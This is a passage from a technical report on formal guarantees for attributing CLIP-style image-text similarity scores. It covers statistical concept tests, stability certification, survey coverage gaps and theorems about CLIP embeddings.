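Each test is a betting game in which the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim in each round. For the first claim, each round swaps the concept amounts of two images. If the claim is true, the swapped pairs are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, so no bet can profit on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the concept is declared important when the wealth reaches 20.

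Testing many concepts requires a stricter threshold. With 20 concepts, the first discovery requires a wealth of 400, the second 200, and so on. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. Concepts that reach the threshold sooner rank higher, but no theorem yet covers the ranking.

The guarantee covers statistical dependence, and a model's output can depend statistically on a concept the model doesn't use. Suppose the embedding is (1, 1) for half of all images and (−1, −1) for the rest. The output of a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is perfectly correlated with a concept that lies along the second, so that concept will correctly count as important under the first test. Conditioning on other concepts can remove such links, but only if the user has listed the right ones.

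For the second and third claims, the guarantee also requires samples from the exact distribution of concepts or embeddings given the observed ones. Teneggi and Sulam could draw such samples with synthetic data, and false alarms stayed within the limit. For CLIP, they had to estimate the distributions from data, so the limit holds only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

The researchers ran the tests on eight image-text models, five of them versions of CLIP. For animal photographs, they gave each species ten concepts that annotators considered present and ten that were absent, then measured the fraction of the ten top-ranked concepts that were present. The first test scored 0.65 and the second 0.57. An older method that fits a linear model to the concepts scored 0.53, and a random ranking would score 0.50. For individual bird photographs, the third test scored 0.93 on a similar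 measure, but there the researchers used human annotations of the concepts instead of CLIP's own similarities.

These scores measure agreement with annotators. They can't confirm the error rate, because nobody knows which discoveries are false in real photographs. A missing concept can also matter, since a lack of stripes is a good reason not to label an image "zebra".

### Certifying that an explanation is stable

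Some explanations select a set of patches, such as the quarter with the highest attributions. The axioms do not guarantee that these patches are enough to produce the model's prediction, or that the prediction will stay the same when a few more are revealed. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows an image that a Vision Transformer classifies as a goldfish from the selected patches, but as an axolotl when a single patch is added.

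They obtain a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new one averages the old one's class probabilities over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. A feature can influence the average only when the mask keeps it, so revealing one feature changes each probability by at most λ. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B when only the selected features are visible, the prediction survives the addition of any r features as long as

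$$r\le\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, the bound is 2.4, which certifies two extra features. The bound cannot exceed 1/(2λ), or four features here. A smaller λ lets the bound certify more features but hides more of every image, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. The bound is also conservative. In attacks on a sample of images, predictions often stayed the same until the attacker had changed up to half of the input.

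The main experiments used a Vision Transformer, a ResNet and a language model, none of which compares images with text. The theorem would apply to CLIP as a classifier, but the guarantee depends heavily on whether the target is the cosine or the softmax probability. One patch could change a smoothed cosine by up to 2λ, or 0.25 at λ = 1/8, so the theorem could not guarantee which of two captions scores higher when they differ by 0.10. Softmax magnifies that difference. If one caption led by 0.10 under every mask, the gap in probability would be 0.9999, enough to certify three extra patches, though heavily masked photographs will rarely produce such a consistent lead.

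Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, remove the need for smoothing by using a weaker guarantee. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by sampling additions and counting how often the prediction stays the same. About 740 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the model or image size.

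If every sampled addition preserves the prediction, 59 samples are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 5% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, which overstates the result. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are 10,879 ways to add up to two more, and about 544 of them (5%) could still change the prediction.

The rate can also hide a pattern of failures. Nearly 99% of those additions involve exactly two patches, so an explanation could fail on every one-patch addition and still score almost 99%. At larger radii, most additions can fall well below the size limit. For example, most ways of adding up to 100 of the remaining 147 patches add around 73.

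On image classifiers, selections from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from integrated gradients and MFABA, and all four did better than random selections. Completeness didn't predict stability here, since integrated gradients enforces it and LIME doesn't. On the language model, the methods were hard to tell apart.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues explain this with the game's dividends. Smoothing multiplies the dividend of a set of k features by λᵏ, so joint effects shrink more when they involve more features. In the toy model at λ = 0.5, the three points from single features shrink to 1.5 and the four from pairs shrink to 1, which lowers the full score from 7 to 2.5. The sampling procedure needs only predictions on masked inputs, so it could be run on CLIP without changing the model.

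## Why formal analyses of image-text explanations are few

By a rough count, nine of the works discussed so far prove something about attributing an embedding or a similarity score, and only four of these cover images paired with captions.

| Work | Inputs | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| Eberle and colleagues, 2020 | two images | pair scores sum to the similarity in ReLU networks without biases |
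| Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022 | one image | completeness without a label |
| Hamilton and colleagues, 2022 | two images | exact Shapley values for a simple model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2022 | one image and sets of examples | how many foil examples are enough |
| Möller and colleagues, 2023 | two sentences | pair scores sum to the similarity in a shifted model |
| Moeller and colleagues, 2024 | image and caption | pair scores sum to a difference of four scores |
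| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | image and caption | completeness at a hidden layer |
| Baniecki and colleagues, 2025 (FIxLIP) | image and caption | conversion of pair scores to a heatmap |
| Baniecki and colleagues, 2026 (Metagame) | any, including image and caption | influences sum to the attribution under study |

A semantic search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026, for work since January 2025 on axioms for attributing dual-encoder similarity, returned five papers. Only two, the FIxLIP and Metagame papers, prove theorems. The search missed Zhu and colleagues' paper from the same period, so a single query can't establish the total.

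### What the surveys cover

Sarpong and Commey collected 105 works for their July 2026 mathematical survey, and 26 of these characterise attribution methods by axioms. None of the 105 is about image-text similarity. The survey's discussion of model families covers tabular models, convolutional networks, text transformers and graph networks, but not dual encoders.

Timing explains only part of this gap. Sarpong and Commey searched between January and April 2025 for work published up to the end of 2024, which excludes FIxLIP. But Hamilton and colleagues' paper was available by 2022 and fits the survey's first search query, which combines names of attribution methods with words such as "axiomatic". The paper has "axiomatic" in its title and analyses both Shapley values and Grad-CAM.

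*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 peer-reviewed studies of explainability in attention-based models, published between January 2020 and January 2024 and found through Scopus and Web of Science. Most of the studies used attention to produce explanations, and few evaluated their explanations systematically. The review sorts models mainly by how they merge their inputs, for example by concatenation or cross-attention, and has no category for contrastive dual encoders, which don't merge their inputs.

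*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* calls the explanation of similarity scores an emerging area and names only two lines of attribution research for text similarity, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP. Lucas Möller, who co-wrote the paper and helped invent integrated Jacobians, would probably know of any others.

The premise therefore holds, with the qualification that theorems do exist and most of those for image-text pairs are recent.

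### Requirements that nobody has matched to a method

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations of each input alone. In one example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a clinical report. One heatmap highlights the lungs and another the words in the report, even though the model ignored the X-ray.

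Agarwal states his requirements as inequalities but doesn't prove that any method meets them. One of them compares two changes when a neutral reference, such as a blank image, replaces input m. The output changes by Δf and the explanation of that input changes by ΔE. There must be constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for all inputs,

$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m$$

For CLIP, every method meets this requirement, even one that always returns a blank heatmap. A cosine can't change by more than 2, so with α = 1 and β = 2 the right side is never positive.

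Setting β to zero makes the requirement meaningful, and a complete attribution method then satisfies it. With the caption fixed and the neutral reference as the baseline, the photograph's attributions sum to its score minus the baseline score, and the baseline's own attributions sum to zero. The absolute changes in the patches' attributions must therefore sum to at least Δf, so the inequality holds with α = 1. This argument and the next are original to this report.

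Agarwal also requires that a small change in one input have only a small effect on the explanation of the other. Shapley values for the image meet this requirement if the text encoder's output changes at a bounded rate. With the caption fixed, a patch's Shapley value is the dot product of the caption's unit vector and the average change the patch causes in the image's unit vector. That average change has length at most 2, so if the caption's vector moves by δ, each patch's value changes by at most 2δ.

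Two useful guarantees thus follow from known properties in a few lines. This suggests that mathematical difficulty isn't the main reason for the scarcity.

### Obstacles that researchers describe

The literature documents several obstacles to formal work, but the claim that any of them caused the scarcity is an inference.

Classical attribution explains one output, usually a class score, for one input. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* rejects all first-order methods because similarity depends on two interacting inputs. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* raises the same objection to integrated gradients.

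But the axioms don't require the input to be a single image or the output to be a label. A photograph and a caption together are one list of numbers, and their similarity is one number. Sarpong and Commey's definition of a model requires only this, so it already includes CLIP. Axioms for pairs of features were also available, since the Shapley–Taylor index dates from 2019. Having separate encoders even makes some proofs easier, as the stability argument shows. Anyone who wants to know which patch matched which word does face a real obstacle, but it seems to come more from how researchers framed the problem than from a limit of the theory.

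One reason is the number of feature pairs. In Baniecki and colleagues' example, a CLIP model with 226 features has 25,425 pairs and about 1.9 million triples. The Metagame paper warns that interactions become hard to interpret as their number grows, and Kibria and colleagues note that adapting model-agnostic methods to several kinds of input takes a lot of computation.

Explanations with many pairs take a lot of computation and are hard to read, but the number of pairs doesn't make theorems harder to prove. The proof that pair scores sum to a total is the same for four features as for 226. Some people still want to see pairs, even though they are hard to read. Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies by Liang and colleagues in which people needed to see pairwise interactions to understand complex multimodal models.

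Sarpong and Commey say that deciding what a missing feature means is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and that an all-zero image is almost always the wrong baseline. Agarwal mentions an all-zero tensor, a blank image and empty text as possible neutral references but does not defend a particular choice.

Choosing a baseline is also a problem in single-image attribution, which still has a large axiomatic literature. Theorists prove results for any fixed baseline and leave the choice to the user. The problem is worse with two inputs, because pairwise methods need two baselines. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is also an open problem whether axioms can characterise Shapley values that fill in missing features with plausible content.

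### Incentives and changes of interest

Researchers can publish a useful heatmap method without proving anything about it, especially if the main test is whether the heatmap highlights the right object. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) illustrates what users look for. It required methods to produce localised heatmaps, work on CLIP without retraining, and be either widely used or specifically adapted to CLIP. It did not require them to satisfy any axioms, which was reasonable for a study of where CLIP finds the evidence for a prompt.

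Localisation scores don't measure faithfulness, as Sarpong and Commey warn, and completeness has been a poor predictor of benchmark results. A proof therefore offers little advantage in benchmark comparisons. Weak incentives to write proofs are a plausible reason for the shortage of formal analyses, but the evidence is indirect. The FIxLIP and Metagame papers contain both theorems and localisation tests, so researchers can do both.

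The impossibility theorem may also have discouraged people from looking for guarantees, but this is pure inference, and the dates count against it. All four image-text works in the table came after Bilodeau and colleagues published the theorem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey respond to the theorem by asking researchers to state their assumptions, not by giving up on axioms.

Evidence is mixed on whether researchers have shifted their attention to generative models. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models the most active open area in explainable AI. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes multimodal explanation research as focusing mainly on CLIP-type models and neglecting those built on language models. Its examples of neglected models date from 2023 and 2024, so this description may be out of date.

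Other recent work shows continued interest in CLIP. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) treats non-generative models such as CLIP as one of three main families, alongside image generators and multimodal language models. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) introduces a method that projects CLIP's embeddings onto concepts described in words, and tests it on five datasets. A general shift towards generative models may have drawn theorists away from CLIP, but it can't explain why so much of the continuing work on CLIP is empirical.

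The most plausible causes seem to be how the problem is framed and the incentives to produce good heatmaps, but neither is well documented. Testing them would require asking researchers why they chose their methods, or comparing how journals and conferences treat papers with and without proofs.

### Theorems about CLIP's embeddings

The formal literature on CLIP itself covers what the embeddings can represent, not how to divide a similarity score among patches and words.

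*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) proves that a model with CLIP's cosine score can't respect all logical operations. Its definition of respecting them is strict, requiring every true description of an image to have a cosine of 1 with it and every false one a cosine of −1.

1. "Dog" is true of the first image, so the two vectors must point in the same direction.
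2. "Dog or cat" is true of both images, so it must point in the same direction as each of them.
3. "Dog" therefore points in the same direction as the second image as well.
4. But "dog" is false of the second image, so it must point in the opposite direction, which is a contradiction.

Brody leaves open what happens if the cosines need only be close to 1 and −1. A short argument, original to this report, gives an exact limit for the example. If true descriptions must score at least c, each step from "dog" to the first image, to "dog or cat", to the second image covers an angle of at most arccos c, so the angle between "dog" and the second image is at most 3 arccos c. But "dog" is a false description of the second image, so its cosine must be −c or lower, which requires an angle of at least 180° − arccos c. Both conditions can hold only if arccos c is at least 45°, so the contradiction remains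 for any c above about 0.71.

Weaker requirements can avoid the contradiction. One such requirement is only that true descriptions have positive cosines with the image and false ones have negative cosines. Any finite list of descriptions can meet it if each description has its own coordinate, and an image's value on that coordinate is 1 when the description is true and −1 when it is false. With eight descriptions, the cosines are 0.35 and −0.35, and every sign is correct, including for descriptions that use "or" and "not".

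None of this affects whether an attribution is valid. Brody's proof uses the positions of whole images and captions, not their parts. Even if a model scores "dog or cat" illogically, Shapley values still divide that score exactly.

*Identifiability* results concern whether training recovers the hidden factors that produced the data. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume that an image and its caption share some content and that each also has its own details. Their loss is lower when encoders give matching pairs similar outputs and spread the outputs widely. They prove that encoders that minimize this loss recover the shared content up to an invertible transformation, so no shared information is lost. The result requires the processes that generate the images and text to be smooth and invertible.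 An informal corollary extends it to CLIP's loss with infinitely many training pairs.

An invertible transformation can change attributions completely. For an original example, suppose the shared content is two independent numbers, one for the dog's prominence and one for the ball's. Each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and appears in its own patch. One pair of encoders outputs both numbers unchanged. A second pair outputs 1 − z instead of the dog's number z and leaves the ball's number unchanged. Matching images and captions still agree perfectly, and the outputs are spread just as widely, so both pairs are optimal under Chen and colleagues' loss.

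Suppose the dog's number is 0.9 in the photograph and the caption, and 0.1 in the baseline image. If the score is a dot product, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the dog patch 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with the first pair of encoders and −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08 with the second. The two pairs are equally good under the identifiability theorem, but their attributions have opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues also prove that some text encoders minimise the loss perfectly but can't detect certain changes to a caption, such as swapping two objects, replacing one or adding one. Such an encoder could give "a bulb in the grass" and "grass in a bulb" the same embedding. The theorem shows only that these encoders exist, not that training produces them. If it does, every image has the same score with both captions, even when parts of the image are hidden. Any method that uses only those scores must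 then produce the same heatmap for both captions, and that heatmap correctly reflects the model's failure to distinguish them.
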